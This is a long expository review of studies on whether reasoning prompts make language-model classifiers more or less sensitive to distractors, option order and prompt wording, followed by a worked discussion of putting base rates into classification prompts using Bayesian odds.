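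The same study also tests distraction more directly. The question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and the prompt includes between one and five irrelevant snippets. The answer is always 2. When the snippets were statements about probability, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When they were Python code, it fell to about 80%. With more reasoning, OpenAI's o3 stayed roughly level on the probability version and improved on the Python version.

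DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed with the requested reasoning budget. But when the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, its accuracy with five probability statements fell from 70% for the shortest traces to 30% for the longest. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the drop, because the ranking compares answers to the same question. Confusion might still explain the drop, if the model tends to keep writing after it has gone wrong.

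A question's resemblance to a famous puzzle can also mislead a model. In one item, two people in a room probably share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy here, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can increase distraction, but not how often it does. Models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which contains school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added.

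*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) tested more realistic distractors. It gave seven reasoning models questions from eleven benchmarks, either alone or with a random document, an unrelated chat history, or text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. BBQ, the set of stereotype questions described earlier, is the benchmark closest to ordinary classification.

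| Accuracy on BBQ | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Similar-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 33.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 62.4% |

Similar-looking text reduced performance far more than random text did. The paper cites the falls to 60.5% and 33.7% as effects of random distractors, but both come from the similar-looking text. Its headline drop of about 80% applies to only one 8B model and uses the harmonic mean of eleven scores, which a single score near zero can pull down sharply. That model's ordinary average fell by 45%.

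Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning leads to worse results when distractors are present. They found that accuracy fell and reasoning traces grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question, but the similarity could have caused both changes. They did not set the length of the traces or compare these models with thinking on and off, so the study can't show whether distractors would have affected the models less with a direct prompt.

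Reinforcement learning on noisy inputs made Qwen3-4B more robust to distracting text, and most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. With similar-looking text added to the input, the model averaged 24.6 across the benchmarks. A prompt designed for finding information in long inputs raised this only to 25.0. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for quoting the useful part of the input raised it to 33.4.

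Emotional wording may also distract a model, for example when it sorts complaints from angry customers. The closest study, *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of changing small models' internal activations, not the effect of emotional wording. The researchers found directions in the activations that correspond to six emotions, and pushed the activations along them while the models made choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They also replaced emotional words in the options with neutral ones. The models' choices shifted systematically, but often unstably and not always as people's choices would.

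A separate check raises doubts about how well the method induced each emotion. When the researchers steered one layer at a time at a strength of 1, the target emotion became the model's most likely self-report in 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness and none for the other four emotions. The main experiments steered a third of the layers at once, which may have worked better. Even if it did, those experiments can't show how an angry sentence in a complaint would affect its label.

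### The order of the options

Models often favour an option because of its position in the list. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this with pairs of investment portfolios. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. Neither choice is correct, since it depends on one's attitude to risk. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and fitted this formula:

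log-odds of choosing the first option = α + κ · D

D is the advantage of the first portfolio on the model's own scale of return and risk, in percentage points of expected return. κ is how strongly the model responds to that advantage. The position bias α is the bonus an option gets for coming first.

When the two portfolios are equally good, D is 0 and only α remains. With a direct prompt, α for Llama-3.1-8B was estimated at 0.172, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first option by e^0.172, or 1.19, and gives it a 54% chance. With a reasoning prompt, the estimate was 2.628, which multiplies the odds by 13.8 and gives the first option a 93% chance.

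| Direct / reasoning | Position bias (α) | Chance of first option if equally good | Bias in points of return (α/κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 / 2.628 | 54% / 93% | 4.5 / 14.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.384 / 1.520 | 59% / 82% | 3.9 / 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 / 2.134 | 67% / 89% | 2.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 / −1.141 | 58% / 24% | 1.0 / −1.9 |

Reasoning also raised κ in all four models, in line with its general tendency to make scores more extreme. A higher κ gives D more weight, and the last column, calculated from the published estimates, corrects for this. Reversing the order changes the sign of D but not of α, so a model that always takes its more probable option picks the same position in both orders whenever |D| < |α/κ|. For Llama, this range of D grew about threefold, although α grew about fifteenfold. For Gemma, κ hardly changed, so the range grew nearly as much as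 α.

Qwen's change of sign is weak evidence, because with a random selection of portfolio pairs and no reasoning its α was −0.97, close to the −1.141 it had with reasoning on the original selection. The bonus evidently varies between pairs, so a single estimate depends on which pairs the researchers use. Llama's direct estimate stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 across ten random selections, so its increase with reasoning is far too large to be due to the choice of pairs. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the position estimates with reasoning.

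Position matters most in close decisions. With direct prompts, seven open models picked the same position in both orders for 42% of portfolio pairs that they valued about equally, and for 14% of pairs that traded a higher return against higher risk. They never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. There are no such counts with reasoning, so it is unknown how many choices the larger bonus changed. In a labelling task, the order of the labels should also matter mainly for borderline items.

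One test of thinking mode found the opposite effect. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3-4B chose the better of two answers to a request, then chose again with the order of the answers swapped. It chose the same answer both times in 83.4% of cases with thinking off and 91.3% with thinking on, so thinking cut the rate of changed choices by almost half.

### The form of the prompt

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared changes to a story with changes to the prompt around it. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the blame lay with the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

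With the standard prompt, the model had to give a verdict and then explain it. In one alternative, it had to give the explanation first. Another moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate text that sets out how the model should behave. In a third, the model received only the story and could give free-form advice, which another model then converted into a verdict.

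The researchers also edited the stories. Surface edits added, removed or altered a trivial detail, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person or removed the forum's jargon. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict. Its first column gives the share of stories that did not get the same verdict in all three runs of the standard prompt.

| Verdicts that changed | Three runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free advice |
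|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Asking for the explanation first changed verdicts about three times as often as surface edits did, and more often than short persuasive additions such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", which changed 10.8%. The paper concludes that the form of the prompt matters more than anything else it tested. That holds for free-form advice, but asking for the explanation first changed slightly fewer verdicts than point-of-view edits did.

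Moving the instructions changed as many verdicts as asking for the explanation first, even though it added no reasoning before the verdict. Most of the effect of explanation-first prompts could therefore come from a general sensitivity to the form of the prompt. The financial news results also suggest this, since GPT-4.1 was less accurate when it had to explain its label after giving it.

The samples also differed, which probably exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The prompt figures come from 100 unedited stories, chosen so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts fell equally into the four blame categories. Among all the stories, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The 100 stories therefore had a larger share of easily changed verdicts than the full set.

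The 55% for free advice includes some errors in converting advice into verdicts. Two people who did the same conversion on a sample agreed on 66% of cases. In free advice, 21% of responses to the unedited stories contained no verdict, and verdicts against the narrator fell to 9.2%, from 38.2% under the standard prompt. A model may still be able to judge who was wrong when its advice includes no verdict.

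Models that reason by default also gave inconsistent verdicts. The researchers tested o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on a larger set of 1,200 original and edited stories with the same balance of verdicts, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed. For the ordinary models, switching between any two of the three structured prompts changed 22.5% to 28.0% of verdicts on the unedited stories. The reasoning models may be a little more stable, but these figures come from different sets of stories.

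The researchers could read the traces of three of these reasoning models and look for signs that the model was checking its own conclusion. Verdicts agreed across prompts for 37.9% of stories where such checks appeared under every prompt, compared with 76.2% where none appeared. Different models tended to check themselves on the same stories, so checking may not have caused the disagreement. Ambiguous stories probably led to both more checking and less stable verdicts.

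### Tests where reasoning helped or made little difference

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also tested five other kinds of bias. For example, the researchers told the judge that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, or that one of the assistants did volunteer work at an animal shelter. In the last test, another model made the worse answer longer.

| Same verdict after the change (Qwen3-4B) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
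|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| "90% of people" said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| One answer credited to a named AI or an expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| One assistant given a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking made the verdicts more consistent on average in all six tests, though a few results for individual types of request went the other way. When the prompt named the source of an answer, for example, thinking lowered consistency on difficult chat requests from 85.7% to 83.7%. The study used slightly different sampling settings with and without thinking and did not measure how often verdicts changed when the same input was run again, so part of each gap may be random variation.

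Most of the improvement came from one type of request. The next table averages the first five tests, because the last covered only two of the four types. The reasoning requests are maths and programming problems.

| Qwen3-4B, thinking off / on | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.1% / 96.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% | 84.2% / 87.7% | 77.1% / 96.1% |
| Consistency, mean of five tests | 95.1% / 95.3% | 80.2% / 85.0% | 92.0% / 94.1% | 83.2% / 96.1% |

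Some of the gain in consistency follows directly from better accuracy. If a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong, so the share of inconsistent pairs can't exceed twice the error rate. That limit is about 46% at 77.1% accuracy and about 8% at 96.1%. A judge that learns to recognise a correct proof therefore has to become less sensitive to its position, even if it has no separate ability to ignore position.

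Higher reasoning effort also helped in Zhuang, Lei and colleagues' *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of small decisions such as whether a product meets a buyer's requirements. It pairs cases that differ in a detail that *should* change the answer. In one pair, the price plus shipping must be below 500.84 kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, and a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85. The rest of the 32-field record stays the same.

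A model gets credit only if it answers every item in a pair or larger group correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero on such pairs. On 1,296 of these items, GLM-5.3 got 81.5% of groups right at its lowest reasoning effort and 93.5% at a higher one, a reduction in failures of about two-thirds. More reasoning can therefore help a model find the one decisive detail among many, which is a large part of resisting distraction. However, the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model ignores an irrelevant change.

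Thinking made no clear difference when Madur reworded moral scenarios. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, it also did not correct the models' trust in sources that sounded methodical, and the traces from that study help explain why.

In one scenario from that study, four people in a message thread disagree about a company's customer retention, and one of them supports an estimate with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they almost always spotted the flaw. In the thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in only 29% of its traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 15%. Noticing the problem often didn't change the answer, as Sonnet still endorsed the source in about half of those traces and Opus in about two-thirds.

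An instruction to check the statistics helped Opus distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones, but did not help Sonnet. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the suspect one), the instruction lowered Opus's score by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. Sonnet's score fell by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, so it followed the suspect source less whether or not the statistics were valid.

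### What could reconcile the results

Part of the pattern depends on whether an answer can be checked. Reasoning improved consistency most in judging maths and programming, and the answers in DecisionPivot can be computed from the record. Calculation can't settle portfolio choices or moral verdicts, where reasoning increased position bias or left verdicts sensitive to the form of the prompt. It also can't settle predictions of who will reoffend, where thinking made labels flip more often when only the person's race changed.

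Longer reasoning can make answers worse even when they are easy to check. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as it reasoned for longer about whether an apple and an orange make two fruits. It was nearly always right without reasoning, so longer traces could hardly improve its accuracy but could lower it a lot. Reasoning seems most likely to reduce sensitivity to irrelevant details when the model's direct answers are often wrong and the input contains enough information to correct them. The grades task fits this explanation, because the prompt contained no evidence about which habits mattered until the researchers added examples.

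The kind of distractor also matters. A random document lowered the scores of the five models in the BBQ table by 2 to 8 points, while similar-looking text lowered them by 19 to 59. An assistant's work at an animal shelter is easy to dismiss as irrelevant, but a probability statement in a counting question looks like part of the problem. Reasoning may help a model reject the first kind of detail and lead it to use the second. GSM-IC is a partial exception, since models coped with its irrelevant sentences even when they reasoned for longer, perhaps because those problems require a calculation anyway.

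Model strength explains less of the variation in these results. Claude Opus 4 got worse at counting, while thinking made the 4B Qwen judge more consistent. Without distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the seven models, but similar-looking text lowered that average by 38%, compared with 30% for gpt-oss-120b. However, nearly all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. GLM-5.3, the most recent model, showed an encouraging gain, but on a task with computable answers.

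Short reasoning traces may help on tasks where long ones do harm, but no single length looks safe for every task. The 4B judge used only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with thinking as it did when answering directly, and longer reasoning did more harm in the counting task. However, Qwen3-32B predicted grades better with longer reasoning, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew.

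The studies also differed in how they obtained the reasoning. Position bias rose most clearly when ordinary small models had to explain a choice before making it, and fell when Qwen3-4B used its thinking mode. Similarly, in the clinical results, thinking raised scores and written steps lowered them. None of these studies tried both methods on the same pairs, so the effect of the type of reasoning can't be separated from the effect of the type of task. A simple way to compare the methods for a particular classifier is to reverse the order of the labels on a few hundred items under each method and count how often the answer changes. Repeating the run in the original order shows how often answers change without any reordering.

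## Putting the base rate into the reasoning prompt

A model that reads one tweet or patient record at a time can't determine how common each label is in the whole collection unless the prompt includes that information. In the grade prediction task, worked examples supplied it and removed most of the harm from long reasoning. Stating the base rate is a simpler way to supply part of this information, and it lets the reasoning start from a known number instead of an implicit guess.

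### Odds, evidence and rare labels

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among cases with the label than among cases without it. The posterior odds are the odds of the label after accounting for the evidence.

Suppose 5% of messages are spam, and one message has a feature that is eight times as common in spam as in other mail. The prior odds of spam are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. Someone who implicitly starts from even odds gets 8 to 1, or about 89%.

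| Base rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of spam after the same evidence | 7% | 30% | 47% | 67% | 89% |

A reasoning trace can contain this mistake even if it has no arithmetic. For example, a trace might list the suspicious features of a message, include the claim that they fit spam better than ordinary mail, and end with the label "spam". This reasoning in effect establishes only that the likelihood ratio is above 1. At a base rate of 5%, spam is the more probable label only if the ratio is above 19.

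Over a whole collection, the result is too many positive labels. If 50 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a feature appears in 80% of spam and 10% of other mail, then 40 spam messages and 95 others have the feature. A model that labels all 135 as spam uses the label nearly three times as often as it should, and 70% of its flags are wrong. Its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% it would get by never using the label.

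If this feature is the only evidence, the correct calculation gives every message a spam probability of either 30% or 1%, so "not spam" is always the more probable label. Labeling every message "not spam" is therefore most accurate, and only the probabilities distinguish the suspicious messages from the rest.

Models can also ignore base rates that are given in the question. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, describes a problem about two machines that make 60% and 40% of a factory's items, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. The task is to find the probability that a defective item came from the first machine. The model compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8, or 62.5%, when the right answer is 5/7, or 71%. If the first machine made only 1% of the items, this shortcut would still give 62.5%, but the right answer would be 1.7%. The model checked its work by confirming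 that its two probabilities added up to 1, but they would do so even if the starting point was wrong.

*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) distinguishes neglect of how common an outcome is from neglect of how common a cue is, and notes that a single decision threshold can't separate the two. For example, a model that labels half of all sincere tweets as sarcastic may have ignored how rare sarcasm is, or it may have treated exaggeration as a cue for sarcasm and ignored how often sincere people exaggerate. Stating the base rate of sarcasm in the prompt addresses only the first problem.

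Stating the base rate in the prompt may help a model that uses a label too often, but it won't help one that can't tell the cases apart. Changing the base rate multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor, so the cases stay in the same order, with the most suspicious message still ranked first.

Models do not always overuse rare labels. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compares predicted and true label rates for 20 Reuters news topics. The base version of the LLaDA model used the topic "earn" too often and most of the rare topics too seldom. Its rates were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.5 for the instruction-tuned version. Anyone adding a base rate to a prompt should therefore first count how often the model already uses each label.

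### A worked template

A full version of such a prompt, for a collection of tweets of which 20% are sarcastic, could contain these instructions:

1. In a random sample of 1,000 tweets from this collection, labelled by three people in October 2026, 200 were sarcastic and 800 were not.
2. Start from those odds, 1 to 4.
3. List what in the tweet points towards sarcasm and what points away from it.
4. For each item, estimate how many times more common it is in sarcastic tweets than in others. Count overlapping items only once.
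5. Combine these estimates with the starting odds. Give the probability of sarcasm, then the label.

For the tweet about the lost bag, the model might estimate that praise straight after a complaint is 12 times as common in sarcastic tweets as in other tweets, exaggeration 1.5 times as common, and the absence of a joking hashtag 0.8 times as common. The combined ratio is 14.4, which changes the starting odds of sarcasm from 1 to 4 into 14.4 to 4, a probability of 78%. Starting from even odds would have given 94% and the same label.

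The starting point matters more when the evidence of sarcasm is weaker. If a tweet's only notable feature is exaggeration, the model would estimate a 27% chance of sarcasm starting from the base rate and 60% starting from even odds. The label would change even though the model gave the exaggeration the same weight both times.

Step 4 is the weakest part because the model's ratios are guesses unless someone has counted how often each feature occurs in labelled tweets. Step 1 includes the source so that the people who maintain the prompt can check the number and replace it when it goes out of date.

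One lighter version is to state only the base rate. Another is to have the model recall how common such cases are before it looks at the details, or estimate how many out of 100 similar cases would carry the label. Researchers have tested these parts separately, mostly outside classification.

### Do models use a rate they are given?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary classification. Open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, without writing out any reasoning. One sentence in the prompt stated that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI.

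Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. A perfect reasoner would therefore multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. On the logarithmic scale that Laubrock used, models before post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) moved by only 6–51% of this amount, multiplying the odds by between 1.2 and 4. Most post-trained models multiplied them by more than 16.

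Models used for labelling are usually post-trained, so the greater risk may be that they overreact to a stated base rate. Suppose a model gives the prior log-odds 1.5 times their proper weight. At a base rate of 5%, it would start from odds of about 1 to 83 instead of 1 to 19, and would give the spam message a probability of 9% instead of 30%.

The models also had problems with these texts that no base rate could fix. They often ranked AI texts as *less* likely than human texts to come from an AI, and in 56% of conditions a model gave almost every text the same answer.

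Larger and newer models at least adjust their estimates in the right direction when the stated base rate changes. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to estimate the chance that a software patch would fail its tests. Lowering the stated failure rate from 50% to 10% lowered the average estimate by 24 percentage points for Grok-4.3, 20 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 18 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for Mistral-medium-3.5.

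Those averages don't show whether the models lowered their estimates enough, because the correct drop varies by patch. It is 40 points for a patch that would otherwise have a 50% chance of failing, but only 7 points for one at 99%. The study also can't show whether giving the models the lower rate made their estimates more accurate, because half of the patches actually failed.

Kudum and colleagues also found a reason to leave the decision threshold out of the prompt. When they told the model that accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, so it should reject at a failure probability of about 0.091, the probability estimates changed by 14–17 points on average. They should not have changed, because how serious an error is has no bearing on whether a patch works. In one condition, Mistral reported exactly the printed threshold as its probability for 37 of 80 patches,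 and for none when the threshold wasn't printed. In the template, it would therefore be safer to have the model give only a probability and let a script choose the label. Models may copy a stated base rate in the same way, which would show up as many cases scored at exactly 20%.

### Prompts that make the model supply the rate

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a simple forecasting prompt on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes/no questions were about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Forecasting resembles classification in that the model assigns a probability to "yes", but here the model also had to supply the base rate from memory.

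With "Base Rate First", the model had to consider how often similar events had happened, then look at the details and adjust its estimate. The frequency prompt was "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" With the Bayesian prompt, the model had to start from a prior and calculate a new probability after each piece of evidence.

The researchers scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

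| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency question | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Plain reasoning prompt | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The gains from the two base-rate prompts were about 5–7% of the average score, and they were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. Base Rate First did no better than a plain reasoning prompt that never mentions base rates. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two base-rate prompts in a second study, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and found a change in score of 0.000.

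The harm from the Bayesian prompt was larger and significant in both analyses, and it occurred in every model. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The second study also tested a prompt, written by expert forecasters, that made the model revise its odds under several imagined conditions. This prompt also raised the Brier score, by 0.023.

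This could happen if a model counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a trace lists three clues, each three times as common when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". If the clues are independent, the odds of "yes" are 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If they are three descriptions of one fact, the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A prompt that requires an update after every clue makes this mistake more likely, and the Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts. But extreme forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because the plain reasoning prompt also moved forecasts well away from 50% and did no harm.

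These results are evidence against steps 4 and 5 of the template, which resemble the two prompts that made forecasts worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the template supplies a measured rate and the forecasting models had to estimate their own. Still, the template is worth comparing with a version that has only the first three steps and a request for a probability.

A general warning about bias is not a good substitute for stating the base rate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The instructions greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement tasks that includes base-rate neglect, anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. That figure may not hold for base-rate neglect alone.

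Training may be able to teach models to consider base rates. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for correct answers, for covering all the evidence and for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation. Accuracy rose on all 11 new tasks. They analysed one model's reasoning traces and found that it mentioned prior probabilities and ruled out rival explanations more often after training, although neither was rewarded directly. They did not measure whether it gave the priors the right weight.

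### Predicting a panel of judges

A prompt can ask the model to predict how a group of people would decide, instead of giving it a base rate. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tried this with GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the precedent favoured upholding or overturning the conviction.

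Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide the case 25 times per version. The share of runs in which it upheld the conviction differed from the share of judges who did by an average of 0.21. When they then asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, the average difference rose to 0.23.

A change from 0.21 to 0.23 means little with about eight judges per version. GPT-4o's predictions are more informative. They barely changed across the four versions of the case, at 18 out of 25 for three and 17 for the fourth, although GPT-4o had responded to the precedent when deciding for itself.

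GPT-4o's nearly constant prediction was closer to the judges' decisions than its own decisions were in one version of the case, and further away in another. The published differences imply that the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 40% of the time when precedent favoured doing so, and the unsympathetic defendant's every time. GPT-4o's own decisions differed from these rates by 60 and 4 percentage points, while its prediction of 72% differed by 32 and 28. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have relied on the general fact that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. If so, it used a base rate and ignored the evidence, which is the reverse of the mistake in the spam example.

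### Writing the rate both ways

Rewording a rate can change a model's answer even when the rate itself stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between phrasings such as "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure" changed seven models' recommendations in 32% of cases. The questions concerned decisions about health, money, education and legal rights, and the possible answers were *yes*, *no* and *uncertain*. About 2% of the changes were between *yes* and *no*, and the rest were into or out of *uncertain*.

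They then tried two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Recommendations that changed | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversational wording, no remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated in a standard form | 6.7% |
| Same wording run again (noise floor) | 7.1% |

Stating both probabilities reduced the changes to the level of noise. Part of that reduction is automatic, because adding the same statement to both versions makes the prompts more alike. The result also concerns only consistency, since most of the questions had no correct answer. Still, it supports the simple precaution of writing "200 were sarcastic and 800 were not" instead of giving only one number.

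### The population's rate and the model's preference

*Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses "base-rate probability" in a different sense, to mean the probability that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D when the question and options contain only placeholder words. This measures the model's preference among answers, whereas the base rate of spam is the share of mail that is spam.

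Moore and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They scored each option by the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether that option was the most correct, and compared three methods. In the first, the model wrote no reasoning. In the second, it reasoned about the whole question before they scored the options. In the third, called APriCoT, the model wrote a separate trace for each option, starting from a prompt such as "Let's evaluate choice A step by step", and they scored only that option after its trace. For the two reasoning methods, they averaged the scores over ten repetitions.

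| Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | Accuracy | Variation in chosen letters associated with letter preference |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.0% | 68% |
| One trace for the whole question | 35.6% | 93% |
| APriCoT, one trace for each option | 42.8% | 35% |
| Correct answers | – | 8% |

With ordinary reasoning, the model chose C almost exclusively and never chose D. Of all the results here, this comes closest to prediction collapse caused by a reasoning prompt. The correct answers are spread about evenly over the letters, so with an accuracy of 35.6%, the model can't have chosen C more than roughly 89% of the time. The unusual scoring method may also be partly responsible for the skew towards C, because the model never wrote down a choice itself.

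The percentages in the last column are less reliable than they look, because each correlation compares only four letters, and four points can line up by chance. For the two methods without separate traces, the correlation was negative, so the model tended to choose a letter less often when its base rate was higher. Moore and colleagues have no explanation for this. The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret, but it comes from one small model with traces of at most 100 tokens. APriCoT also needs four times as many traces.

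On MMLU, removing a letter preference brings the answers closer to the true distribution, because each letter is correct about equally often. On spam, the base rate would also have to be added, because a model with no preference between "spam" and "not spam" starts from even odds, the same starting point that led to 89%.

Adding the base rate without removing the model's preference for one label can also fail. Suppose a preference for "spam" multiplies the model's odds by 4. Even if the model uses the stated rate of 5% correctly, it gives the message from the first example spam odds of 32 to 19, or a probability of 63%, and labels it incorrectly. If the preference is for "not spam" by the same factor, the probability of spam is about 10%. A test on inputs with no content, such as the grey images shown to MedGemma, can reveal the preference before the prompt is changed.

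### How little of this is ordinary classification

None of these studies adds a measured base rate to a reasoning prompt for labelling texts and checks the labels against human ones. Laubrock used a real labelling task and a stated rate, but no reasoning. Kudum and colleagues had the models give a rationale, but the lower rate was false for their test set. The other evidence comes from forecasts, legal decisions, personal advice and exam questions. Experiments have not shown that putting a base rate in the prompt works, but it is reasonable to try because the arithmetic is sound.

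### Objections

**The rate may be wrong.** In the spam example, an outdated rate of 5% gives a probability of 30%, when a current rate of 20% would give 67%. It can also be unclear which population's rate to use, as with the sarcasm tweets, where the training and test sets had different rates. Rates estimated from human labels can be wrong too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people annotating medical images miss more cases of a condition when it is rare. If 5% of images show a disease, and annotators miss 40% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the others, the rate calculated from their labels will be about 4%.

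**The base rate may reflect bias.** If the police search one neighbourhood more often than another, more of its residents will have arrests on record, even if people in both places commit the same number of crimes. A model that starts from the arrest rate carries this difference into every prediction. A model's own errors can also distort the rate. If a forum estimates its rate of abuse from the posts a model flagged last month, and the model flagged too many, the estimate will be too high. Putting that estimate in the prompt can lead the model to flag too many posts again.

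**Separate base rates for different groups may be unfair.** A single rate for the whole population multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but with group rates, two people with identical evidence can get different predictions. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8, a person from a group with a 5% default rate has a 30% chance of default, while a person from a group with a 10% rate has a 47% chance. A lender that refuses anyone above 40% would refuse only the second person. In the paired tests for sex and race, a prompt with group rates would create flips by design, however accurate the rates were. Whether that is acceptable is a legal and moral question, even if group rates make predictions more accurate on average.

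**Models may avoid using the base rate.** *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem about a man and a woman, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then were told that the man (or the woman) had recently performed surgery and estimated again. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule requires. But they rated a person who reasoned the same way as incompetent and immoral, and did so more harshly than human participants had.

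The first part of the result is weak evidence that the models use base rates, because in at least 99% of trials they put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. If only doctors operate, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The second part suggests that a model may resist a prompt that relies openly on group rates, although Vitali and Banaji did not test this directly.

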